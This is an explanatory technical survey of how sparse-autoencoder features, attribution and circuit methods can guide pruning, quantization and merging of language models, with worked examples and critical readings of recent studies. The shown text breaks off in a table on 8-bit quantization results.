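# Using Interpretability Features to Compress, Merge and Edit Language Model Weights: Reversibility and Validation

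## What are interpretability features, and how do they relate to a model's weights?

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Engineers change weights after training to make a model smaller, combine two models into one, or remove an unwanted behaviour. Interpretability researchers instead mostly study the numbers a model computes while it processes text, which they try to split into recognizable components called features. Most work that uses features to decide how to change weights dates from 2025 and 2026.

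An engineer might need to halve the memory used by Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model whose roughly 2.6 billion weights occupy about 5.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The usual methods delete or round weights by a simple numerical rule. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) also provides a dictionary of the model's features, with at least 16,384 entries for each of its 26 layers. Some entries seem to track things the engineer's product needs, and others things it will never encounter. Whether the engineer should use the dictionary to choose which weights to remove depends on what an entry is and how it connects to any particular weight, and that connection is looser than one might expect.

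### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights stay fixed after training unless somebody edits them. When the model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), it turns the token into a vector of numbers, and each layer computes further vectors from that one. These vectors, called activations, are temporary and vary with the text.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B this vector has 2,304 entries. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both read from the stream and add their output back to it:

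stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Lieberum and colleagues point out that earlier layers can affect later ones only through the residual stream. A single attention or MLP output is usually a small fraction of the stream, so even a large relative error in that output changes the stream only slightly. A large relative error in the stream itself does much more harm to the model's predictions.

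### How a sparse autoencoder defines a feature

The individual entries of an activation vector rarely mean anything on their own; one entry may be high on legal text, on recipes and on closing brackets. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. An encoder scores every direction, a sparsity step sets most scores to zero, and a decoder adds up what is left:

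f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, with n entries, and x̂ is its reconstruction. f is a list of M feature strengths, with M much larger than n. The columns of W_dec are the directions d₁, …, d_M, each of length 1. A feature is one of these columns together with its strength on each token.

The symbol σ stands for the sparsity step, and designs differ mainly here. The older one sets negative scores to zero (ReLU) and adds a penalty on the size of the strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep only the k largest scores (TopK). Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which zeroes every score below a threshold that training sets separately for each feature. Its training loss is

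L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. Researchers usually report the first term as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the mean activation.

In a small example, the activation is x = (1, 2) and the SAE has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each direction by its dot product with x, and all biases are zero. The scores are 1, 2 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A TopK step with k = 1 keeps only the third score, so f = (0, 0, 2.2) and x̂ = 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The error is (−0.32, 0.24), with squared length 0.16. The squared length of x is 5, so if the average activation were zero, the SAE would leave 0.16/5 = 3.2% of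 this token's activation unexplained.

But x also equals d₁ + 2d₂ exactly. The loss above is 0.16 + λ for the description with one feature and 2λ for the description with two, so the first has the lower loss whenever λ exceeds 0.16. The list of "active features" for the same activation therefore depends partly on λ, the penalty per feature, which the researcher sets.

### From activations back to weights

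Features live in activation space: each is a direction that an activation can point in. An engineer who compresses a model works in weight space, where a point is a complete setting of all 2.6 billion numbers. A layer's weight matrix connects the two, because it turns an input activation into an output activation. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, write this for one linear layer as x = W x_in. If an edit changes W to W + ΔW, the output becomes

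x′ = x + ΔW x_in

so the damage depends on the weight change and on the inputs that meet it.

The toy activation (1, 2) could come from a layer whose inputs on this token are x_in = (1, 10) and whose weight matrix has first row (0.8, 0.02) and second row (0.4, 0.16), since 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and 0.4 + 1.6 = 2. Deleting the smaller weight in the second row, 0.16, gives x′ = (1, 0.4). The scores become 1, 0.4 and 0.92, so the SAE's active feature changes from feature 3 to feature 1. Deleting the larger weight, 0.4, instead gives x′ = (1, 1.6), and feature 3 stays active at a strength of 1.88. Deleting the smaller weight has the larger effect because that weight multiplies a larger input.

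Going from a desired change in activations to a change in weights is harder than the reverse, because many weight changes have the same effect on a given token. Lowering the weight 0.16 to 0.12 yields (1, 1.6), as does deleting the weight 0.4. But on another token, with x_in = (10, 1), lowering the 0.16 changes the second output from 4.16 to 4.12, while deleting the 0.4 changes it to 0.16. We may learn from a feature quite precisely what should change on the tokens where it is active, but still not know which weights to edit, and that choice determines the effect on other tokens.

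In a real model, features are further removed from the weights. A residual-stream feature halfway up the network depends on weights in all the layers below, through attention and several nonlinear steps, so it can't be traced to one place in the weights. Transcoders, which are related to SAEs, narrow this gap somewhat. They predict an MLP's output from its input, so they describe a computation, whereas SAEs describe a state. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) released transcoders and SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. However, a transcoder is still an approximation separate from the model's weights, and editing it does not change them.

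### Common weight changes and two measures of their effect

Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones. Wanda, a widely used alternative, multiplies each squared weight by the average squared value of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Based on the first token above, Wanda would remove the 0.4 weight and keep the 0.16 weight. Zeros save memory only if the storage format or the hardware can skip them.

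Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) studies round-to-nearest quantization. In this scheme, each output channel of a matrix has a step size s, equal to the channel's largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1 for b bits. Every weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of s. With 4 bits and a largest absolute weight of 0.7, the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero, as if it had been pruned.

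A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from, τ = θ_tuned − θ_base. It records in weight space everything that the extra training changed. Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. A common variant adds scaled task vectors to a shared starting model:

θ_merged = θ_base + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

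The models need the same architecture and usually the same base model, because otherwise there is no reason to expect weights at the same position to correspond. When two task vectors change a weight in opposite directions, adding them partly cancels both changes.

To see what such a change did, researchers nearly always begin with perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before it) )

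A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity also depends on how the text is split. Duan measured Gemma 2 2B at 6 bits on separate blocks of 256 tokens and found perplexity about 4% worse than at full precision, but with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens it was better than at full precision.

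KL divergence compares two models directly. If p is the original model's distribution over the next token and q the edited model's, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary, and researchers average the result over many positions. It is zero only if the two distributions agree. If the original splits its probability 0.8 to 0.2 between two words and the edited model splits it evenly, the divergence is about 0.19. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. An edit that leaves this probability alone and moves the remainder from one wrong word to another will not show up in perplexity at all, and it will show up in KL divergence. Neither formula contains features, and Duan reports a case where perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the active features degraded.

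### Reading, intervening and editing

Researchers use features in three ways, which differ in how much they interfere with the model. The least invasive is to pass a copy of the activation through the SAE and record which features are active, which doesn't change the model's output.

A runtime intervention changes the activation before the next layer receives it. In the toy example, switching off feature 3 means subtracting 2.2 × d₃ from x and passing the result, (−0.32, 0.24), to the next layer. An intervention can also amplify a feature, or replace the whole activation with its reconstruction x̂, which adds the SAE's error to the model's computation. It leaves the stored weights unchanged and can be limited to chosen prompts or tokens.

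A weight edit replaces W with W + ΔW. It needs no SAE and adds no overhead at runtime, which makes it useful when memory or speed matters. But it applies to every input, including those on which the feature that motivated it is inactive, and undoing it generally requires a saved copy of the original weights.

Gupte and colleagues do all three in their experiments. They read features to see how well an SAE still reconstructs the activations of a pruned model. They also switch features off at runtime, for example to break a spurious link between gender and profession. The pruning itself is a weight edit. They use features mostly to evaluate this edit, but features also shaped it at a coarse level. Pruning the middle layers worsened the SAE scores most, which guided a second scheme that varies the share of weights removed from layer to layer. Ordinary pruning rules still picked the individual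 weights within each layer. The engineer with the dictionary wants to use features to pick those weights too, which is a more demanding use.

### Known limits of the dictionaries

SAEs leave out part of every activation. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation. The SAE preserved 98.2% of performance on the measure common at the time, which compares the loss with that of a model whose activation is set to zero. The same loss corresponded to a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The compute comparison is more informative, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

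Enlarging an SAE's dictionary reduces its reconstruction error only up to a point. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. In the middle layers it examined, the remainder stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed sparsity. Both the predictable part and the remainder raised the model's loss in proportion to their size. This is a problem for engineers because any rule that scores weights by their effect on features would give a low score to a weight that serves only the unexplained part of the activation.

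The features an SAE learns also depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for those weights. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared, compared with 42% in SAEs with 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M. Many of the unshared features had sensible explanations, so a clear label does not mean that retraining with another seed would produce the same feature.

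*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports greater stability. Across 96 seeds on one layer of GPT-2, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The difference is probably due in part to definition and scale. The study matched decoder directions only, on a small model with 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Masking unstable features did far less damage to reconstruction and prediction than masking a quarter as many stable ones. Although the individual directions of the unstable features changed from seed to seed, together they spanned much the same region of activation space. A score for weights should therefore be more reproducible across seeds if it is based on stable features, or on a whole region, than if it is based on a single unstable feature.

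Two SAEs can reconstruct activations almost equally well yet learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features in one standard SAE design strictly matched those in the reference, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

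Whether features correspond to concepts that the model itself uses is the hardest thing to check, because nobody has a true list of those concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using synthetic activations mixed from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. On activations from real models, they compared normal SAEs with versions whose directions or encoders were wholly or partly random, and the scores were close (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing). The word "random" needs some caution, because in one version training could still turn each direction until its cosine with the starting point fell to 0.8,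 which leaves 36% of its squared length free. Even so, a good score on an editing benchmark is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own components.

This difficulty may not be limited to SAEs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of a simple logical function, and found many incompatible explanations that passed the field's tests perfectly. One response they discuss is to judge an explanation only by whether it helps predict or control the network, rather than look for a single correct one. By that standard, an engineer needs to know only whether a model pruned using the dictionary is better than one pruned to the same size without it, not whether the features are real.

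## Can features tell us which weights to compress?

Deleting half of a model's weights requires a score that ranks them. The usual scores take little compute and don't use interpretability tools. Two studies from 2026 used SAEs to decide how heavily to prune different parts of a language model, but neither shows an advantage over a strong ordinary method at the same size. Methods based on other interpretability signals have beaten weak baselines, and one came close to a strong baseline.

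### The ordinary criteria

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone, whereas Wanda ranks them by squared weight times average squared input. Wanda compares weights only within a row of the matrix, so every output of the layer loses the same share of its weights. SparseGPT treats each layer as a regression problem, removing some weights and adjusting the rest so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. To do this, it approximates the second derivatives of the output error, which takes more time and memory.

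*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT, even though Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights. Its successor, Wanda++, adds gradient information and lowers perplexity by up to 32% compared with Wanda, while still pruning a model with 7 billion weights in under ten minutes on one GPU. A feature-based method for pruning individual weights should beat at least Wanda and SparseGPT, because magnitude pruning is a weak baseline.

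### Perturbation energy

Gupte and colleagues put the three criteria on a common scale. Deleting weights changes a layer's output by δ = ΔW x_in. They call the average squared length of this change the perturbation energy, ε². The squared length of a vector is its product with itself, so

ε² = E‖ΔW x_in‖² = E[x_inᵀ ΔWᵀ ΔW x_in]

where E is the average over tokens. The weight change is the same on every token, so the averaging affects only the products of pairs of inputs. If S = E[x_in x_inᵀ] is the matrix of these averages, called the second-moment matrix, then

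ε² = tr(ΔW S ΔWᵀ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a single output with two inputs, whose weights change by a and b, this comes to a²S₁₁ + b²S₂₂ + 2abS₁₂.

Suppose the two weights are 0.2 and 0.5, and their average squared inputs are 100 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2, which causes an average squared output error of 0.04 × 100 = 4. Wanda removes the 0.5 instead, and the error is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, a sixteenth as much.

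Magnitude pruning minimizes the energy only if S is proportional to the identity matrix, meaning all inputs have the same average square and no two vary together. Wanda uses the diagonal of S and ignores the S₁₂ term. SparseGPT approximately minimizes the full expression.

The off-diagonal terms can matter a lot. If two inputs are always equal, with an average square of 1, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, their contributions cancel, so deleting both weights doesn't change the output. Wanda would estimate the mean squared error as 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If both weights are 0.5, deleting both gives an error of 1, twice Wanda's estimate. SparseGPT could instead delete one and raise the other to 1, leaving the output unchanged.

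### The bound on SAE error

Gupte and colleagues use the energy to bound the error of a frozen SAE, one trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the pruned one. They assume that the SAE is Lipschitz with some constant L: if its input moves by a given distance, its output moves by at most L times that distance. Pruning moves the activation by δ and its reconstruction by at most L‖δ‖, so the gap between the two grows by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖. Squaring this, averaging over tokens and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

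error after pruning ≤ ( √(error before pruning) + (1 + L) ε )²

If the squared error was 0.16 before pruning and L is 1, the upper bound is 1.96 for Wanda's choice in the example above and 19.36 for magnitude pruning's choice. The actual errors may be far lower.

The Lipschitz assumption holds for ReLU, as Gupte and colleagues point out, but it fails for the Gemma Scope SAEs used for their main results, where a feature's strength jumps from zero to the full score at the JumpReLU threshold. With a threshold of 1, raising the score from 0.999 to 1.001 raises the feature's strength from 0 to 1.001, so the strength changes about 500 times as much as the score. This ratio grows without bound as the step across the threshold shrinks, so no finite L satisfies the assumption.

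One can repair the bound, because a JumpReLU with threshold θ is a shifted ReLU plus a step of height θ. The shifted ReLU is Lipschitz, and the step adds at most the sum of the thresholds of the features that pruning switches on or off. But this extra term depends on how many features lie close to their thresholds, which perturbation energy doesn't measure. For the Gemma models, therefore, the experiments support the ranking of pruning methods, but the theorem doesn't.

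### Four tests of a frozen SAE

For the main experiments, Gupte and colleagues pruned Gemma 2 2B to 50% sparsity and applied the original SAEs at all 26 layers. They scored the results with four kinds of test from SAEBench, a public test suite for SAEs.

The first kind measures reconstruction. It includes the share of variance explained and a KL score, which is based on the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. A score of 1 means no divergence, and 0 means the reconstruction is as harmful as setting the activation to zero.

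Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to fire on particular words because more specific features have taken over its role. For example, a feature for "short" may fire in place of the feature for "starts with S". If the general feature fires on seven of ten S-words and more specific features cover the other three, absorption is 30%, and a lower rate is better.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether setting features to zero can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation. Gupte and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on data in which all professors are men and all nurses are women. It scores 95% on such data by using gender, while a classifier trained on balanced data scores 75%. If the first classifier drops to 80% when the gender features are set to zero, the SCR score is (80 − 95)/(75 − 95) = 0.75.

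Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures how much more an intervention affects its target than other concepts. Suppose switching off the "book" features lowers a book classifier's accuracy by 30 points, and lowers the accuracy of the electronics and home supplies classifiers by 5 and 1 points, an average of 3. The score is then 30 − 3 = 27 points.

Averaged over all layers, the results were:

| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
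|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| SCR | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| TPP | 0.0450 | 0.0131 | 0.0330 | 0.0325 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the KL score by 2%, SCR by 36% and TPP by 71%. A reconstruction score can therefore stay nearly the same even when interventions on features have largely stopped working. Absorption was slightly better in all three pruned models than in the original, so it is hard to use as a measure of damage here.

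The results only partly fit the theory. Gupte and colleagues claim that magnitude pruning does worst "without exception" across metrics and layers, but their layer-by-layer figures include several exceptions. In layers 22 and 23, for example, SCR is higher under magnitude pruning than under the other two methods or in the unpruned model. Energy also doesn't predict the order of the two better methods. SparseGPT has lower measured energy than Wanda in the early, middle and late layers, but Wanda does better on eight of the nine measures averaged over the network. These two differ only modestly in energy, whereas magnitude pruning has roughly twice the energy of either and does score worse on most measures, as the theory predicts.

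Results were broadly similar in the other models. In Pythia 70M, magnitude pruning cut the KL score from 0.926 to 0.642, while Wanda and SparseGPT kept it near 0.88. In Mistral 7B, for which SAEs were available at only three layers, none of the methods lowered SCR noticeably.

### Giving layers different sparsities

Overall, scores fell most in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. Under Wanda, SCR fell by 21% in layers 9–17, compared with 13% in earlier layers and 4% in later ones. The pattern is less clear under magnitude pruning, where TPP and variance explained both fell slightly more in the late layers than in the middle ones.

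Perturbation energy is lowest in the middle layers. The formula treats a layer's inputs as unchanged, but in a pruned model the earlier layers have already altered them. Gupte and colleagues suggest that this accumulated damage hurts the middle layers. Damage from even more of the network reaches the late layers, but they mostly fare better. The researchers attribute this to late layers working on a representation that is already complete, but they did not test this explanation.

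Based on these results, they tried a schedule that removes 20% of the weights in the first layer, increases the share steadily to 60% towards the middle of the network, and keeps it there for the remaining layers. The schedule protects the early layers so that less damage reaches the middle ones. At the same average sparsity of 50%, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT, about 30% in both cases.

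This is the most encouraging result for SAE-guided compression of a language model, but it comes from one model at one sparsity, and a perplexity of 98 is still high. Gupte and colleagues call it preliminary. They did not compare it with OWL, an ordinary method that sets each layer's sparsity by how many unusually large activations it has. It is also unclear whether the SAEs were needed, since an engineer could discover that the early layers should be pruned less by trying a few schedules and comparing perplexity.

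### Where features could change the ranking

There is a mathematical reason why features have trouble going beyond layer budgets to the choice of individual weights. Perturbation energy counts errors in every output direction equally. An engineer who cares about particular features could count errors along their directions more heavily, by replacing ‖δ‖² with δᵀMδ, where the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. Deleting a single weight w in row i and column j then costs, on average,

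M_ii × w² × S_jj

This is Wanda's score multiplied by a constant for each row. Wanda compares weights only within a row, so the ranking doesn't change. The features can still shift pruning from one row, head or layer to another, and they can matter when several deletions interact.

Features could change the order within a row only by changing which tokens count. In the earlier example, the first input had an average square of 100 over all text. If it averages only 1 on the tokens where the engineer's features are active, deleting the 0.2 causes an error of 0.04 on those tokens and deleting the 0.5 still causes an error of 0.25, so the order reverses. The engineer might get much the same benefit without an SAE by computing S on text from the product's domain. A fair test of feature-guided pruning would include that as a control.

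### Capability-Guided Compression

Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, uses features to shift pruning between attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The method trains a separate SAE on each head's output and computes three numbers from it, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- breadth, the share of the SAE's features that fire on at least a minimum fraction of tokens;
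- entropy, which measures how evenly the firing is spread over the features;
- consistency, the average overlap between the sets of features active on inputs from different subject areas, where overlap means the number of shared features divided by the number active on either input.

The head's "capability density" is the geometric mean of the three:

density = (breadth × entropy × consistency)^(1/3)

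Gupta argues that denser heads, whose activity is spread over more features, should keep more of their weights because they have little redundancy. Deleting any share of a dense head's weights should destroy a similar share of its features, whereas a head dominated by a few features could lose most of its weights safely. Gupta assumes that when firing is spread evenly across features, the head's output is also spread across many directions, but concedes that this is only roughly true.

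The three ingredients can also offset each other, so that heads with opposite behavior get about the same density. Gupta's SAEs have 512 features, of which 25 are active on each token. A head that always activates the same 25 has a breadth of 0.05, an entropy of 0.52 and a consistency of 1. A head that activates a random 25 each time has a breadth and entropy of 1 and a consistency of about 0.025. Both get a density of about 0.29, before a further rescaling that treats them alike.

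Across the 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium, density had a rank correlation of −0.054 with Wanda scores. Gupta presents this as the main finding, since it means that density is a new signal rather than a restatement of an old one. But the low correlation doesn't show that density is useful, because random scores for 384 heads would typically have a correlation with Wanda of about 0.05, positive or negative.

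A link between density and the damage from removing a head would be better evidence. Gupta zeroed each head in turn and measured the rise in perplexity. The rank correlation between density and that rise was −0.077, which is not statistically significant and has the opposite sign from what the theory predicts.

Gupta then removed half of the weights in the heads' output projections, the matrices through which heads write to the residual stream. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 26.68. Pruning all heads equally by magnitude raised it to 27.57, and pruning the densest heads least raised it to 27.87. As a control, Gupta pruned the densest heads most and got 27.86. If density identified the heads worth protecting, this control should have had a clearly higher perplexity than the allocation that protected them. Instead, the two did almost equally badly, and both did worse than equal pruning,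 which used only weight magnitudes.

Gupta offers three explanations: the heads of GPT-2 Medium are too alike (their densities all fall between 0.63 and 0.80), perplexity misses losses in reasoning, and the SAEs had too little training. The third is quite plausible. The SAEs were trained on 65,536 tokens. SAEs on Gemma 2 2B were trained on about 76 times as many, and those of one standard design still shared few features with a well-trained reference. The explanation about reasoning may also be right, but GPT-2 Medium is too weak to test it with a reasoning benchmark. Without results from a larger model, there is no evidence that density helps.

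SAE features have had a more visible effect on head pruning in image models. Lee and Har (2026), in *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers*, amplified features in the final layer to influence a policy that removes heads dynamically. For images of bowls, one class picked as an example, accuracy rose from 76% to 82% while the share of heads in use fell from 72% to 33%. Dynamic pruning saves computation but generally keeps all the weights in storage, because another input may need them.

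### Pruning by attribution

Other interpretability methods, known as attribution methods, score a component by its effect on the model's output instead of using a dictionary. Researchers used attribution for pruning before they applied SAEs to language models. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) removed the neurons with the lowest attribution in each layer, without retraining, and reported better results than other pruning methods in most cases. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) applies attribution-based pruning to reasoning.

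In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) examined how reliable the scores are. To score an attention head, Mishra replaced its output with its average and measured how much the loss rose on a chosen set of tokens. Mishra tested four models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, on grade-school maths problems.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, removing the 40 heads (of 336) with the lowest attribution scores on the model's reasoning tokens cut accuracy from 63% to roughly half that. Removing the 40 heads with the smallest weights cut it to 1.2%. Attribution clearly beat magnitude, but Mishra tested no stronger baseline. Mishra also chose 40 because removing that many heads halves accuracy, and a model that loses half its accuracy along with 12% of its heads is not very useful. The advantage may be different when fewer heads are removed.

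The choice of tokens mattered nearly as much as the choice of method. When Mishra scored heads on the final answer instead of the reasoning, accuracy after pruning was 27.6 points lower in the DeepSeek model and 32.2 points lower in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A model has usually stated its answer in its reasoning before it gives the final answer, so its loss on the answer tokens is almost zero and most heads get scores too small to rank. In the DeepSeek model, a single head accounted for 97% of the total score. For the two 7B models, the estimated gaps were 20.5 and −1.1 points, with intervals too wide to show whether the choice of tokens mattered.

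Mishra's abstract states that perplexity barely changes when the wrong tokens guide the pruning. The detailed results contradict this for the DeepSeek model, whose loss on reasoning tokens was 3.18 higher with the wrong tokens, which multiplies perplexity by about 24. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the choice of tokens that gave lower loss did also give lower accuracy, but the accuracy gap was uncertain.

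Mishra's results on small units are discouraging for engineers who want to select individual weights. Removing a single MLP neuron from the DeepSeek model changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, well below the rounding noise of about 0.0001. When Mishra ranked neurons on two separate halves of the data, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.06, though it rose to 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. Adding up individual scores also failed to predict the effect of removing a group. In all 50 groups examined, the individual effects summed to a fall in loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 90% of them. A neuron has thousands of weights, so scores for single weights would presumably be even noisier.

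Mishra also tried to isolate the components that matter specifically for reasoning, but protecting those worked worse than protecting the components with the highest overall scores. The parts of a network that serve one capability may be hard to separate from the parts that serve everything, so an engineer may not be able to keep only what a product needs.

Attribution can also undervalue components that work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Dylan and Ryan went to the store, Dylan gave a popsicle to". Some attention heads stop others from picking the wrong name. A fast attribution method gave these heads low scores and dropped several of them at high sparsity, although the task depends on them. Gu and colleagues pruned connections to explain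 how the model does the task, not to shrink it, but similarly low scores could lead a compression method to remove weights the model needs.

### Pruning by circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for a particular behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and using circuits, compares circuit-based scores with ordinary ones at equal size. It removed 30% of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in whole units and tested the result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the unpruned model scores 75.5%. The ordinary scores included Taylor pruning, which uses gradients to estimate how much deleting a unit would change the loss.

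| Score used for pruning | Type | Accuracy retained | Approximate accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | ordinary | 102.7% | 78% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | circuit | 98.6% | 74% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | circuit | 92.7% | 70% | 56 |
| EAP | circuit | 86.6% | 65% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | circuit | 57.1% | 43% | 36 |
| Random | control | 51.9% | 39% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | circuit | 50.2% | 38% | 1,407 |
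| Magnitude | ordinary | 50.1% | 38% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | ordinary | 50.1% | 38% | 13,000 |

The best circuit score came within about three accuracy points of Taylor pruning, but the test used one model, one task and one random seed, so that difference may not be real. Three of the five circuit scores beat Wanda by a wide margin, but Wanda was designed to compare individual weights within a row. Here it had to rank whole units, and it did no better than random removal. The retention figures also make the weaker methods look better than they are, because an accuracy of 38% or 43% on yes-or-no questions is below the 50% expected from guessing.

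Taylor pruning resembles some circuit methods. Like EAP, it uses gradients to estimate a change in loss. But EAP usually estimates the effect of replacing an activation with one from an altered prompt, while Taylor pruning estimates the effect of deletion, which is the change the engineer plans to make. That might explain Taylor pruning's lead.

*CircuitKIT* also tested whether circuits that explain the behaviour better are better guides to pruning. It measured explanation by how much of the behaviour a circuit recovers when the remaining components receive activations from altered prompts. Across ten scoring methods, this recovery had a correlation of −0.78 with retained accuracy, so circuits that explained the behaviour better tended to give worse pruned models. In a wider set of experiments, the sign of the correlation varied across tasks, so recovery is a poor basis for choosing a pruning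 method.

Quantization was less sensitive to the choice of score. *CircuitKIT* stored weights at 3 bits and used the scores to decide which 5% of components to keep at higher precision. How well a circuit recovered behaviour under altered prompts again did not predict retained accuracy. A stricter measure, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero, did predict it, with a correlation of 0.73 over nine scoring methods. But overall, the circuit-guided choice was merely not significantly worse than a uniform assignment at the same budget, which gives an engineer little reason to find a circuit first.

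## Do the features still describe the model after compression?

An engineer who uses a feature dictionary to prune Gemma 2 2B will probably want to keep using the dictionary afterwards, for example to monitor the smaller model. But the dictionary describes the original model's activations, and compression changes them. When Duan rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to 8 bits, 99% of the active features kept nearly the same firing pattern. At 6 bits only about half did, although perplexity was barely 1% worse than at 8 bits. The evidence on pruning is less reliable, because the most detailed study probably overstates how many features survive.

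### Two ways to measure survival

Researchers can train a new SAE on the compressed model and look for each old feature in it. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) does this by comparing decoder directions. It counts an old feature as surviving if that feature and one in the new SAE are each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Alternatively, researchers can keep the original SAE frozen, run the same text through both models, and correlate each feature's strengths token by token. Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 0, 2 and 4 on four tokens in the original model. If the compressed model gives 0, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1, because correlation ignores a uniform change of scale. If it gives 0, 0, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0.64, even though the feature still fires on the same two tokens.

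If compression adds independent noise to a feature's strength, a correlation of c means the noise's standard deviation is √(1/c² − 1) times the feature's. This ratio is 0.48 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.73 at 0.5. So a feature can pass a cutoff of 0.9 with noise about half as large as its normal variation.

Retraining the SAE on the compressed model mixes changes in the model with changes in the SAE, since even two SAEs trained on the same model differ. For studies of fine-tuning, *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* describes retraining the SAE with the same recipe on the unchanged model and treating the resulting drift as the baseline. The same control would work for compression. Using a frozen SAE avoids the need for this control, but it can't show whether a feature has disappeared or has turned to a nearby direction, where a new SAE would find it.

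### Rounding from 8 to 4 bits

Duan applied frozen SAEs to layer 4 of Pythia 70M, a small research model, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, on Wikipedia text. Duan counted a feature as active if it fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, and sorted the active features by correlation into survivors (above 0.9), degraded features (0.5 to 0.9) and damaged features (below 0.5).

| Bits | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived |
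|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +1.0% | 98.3% |
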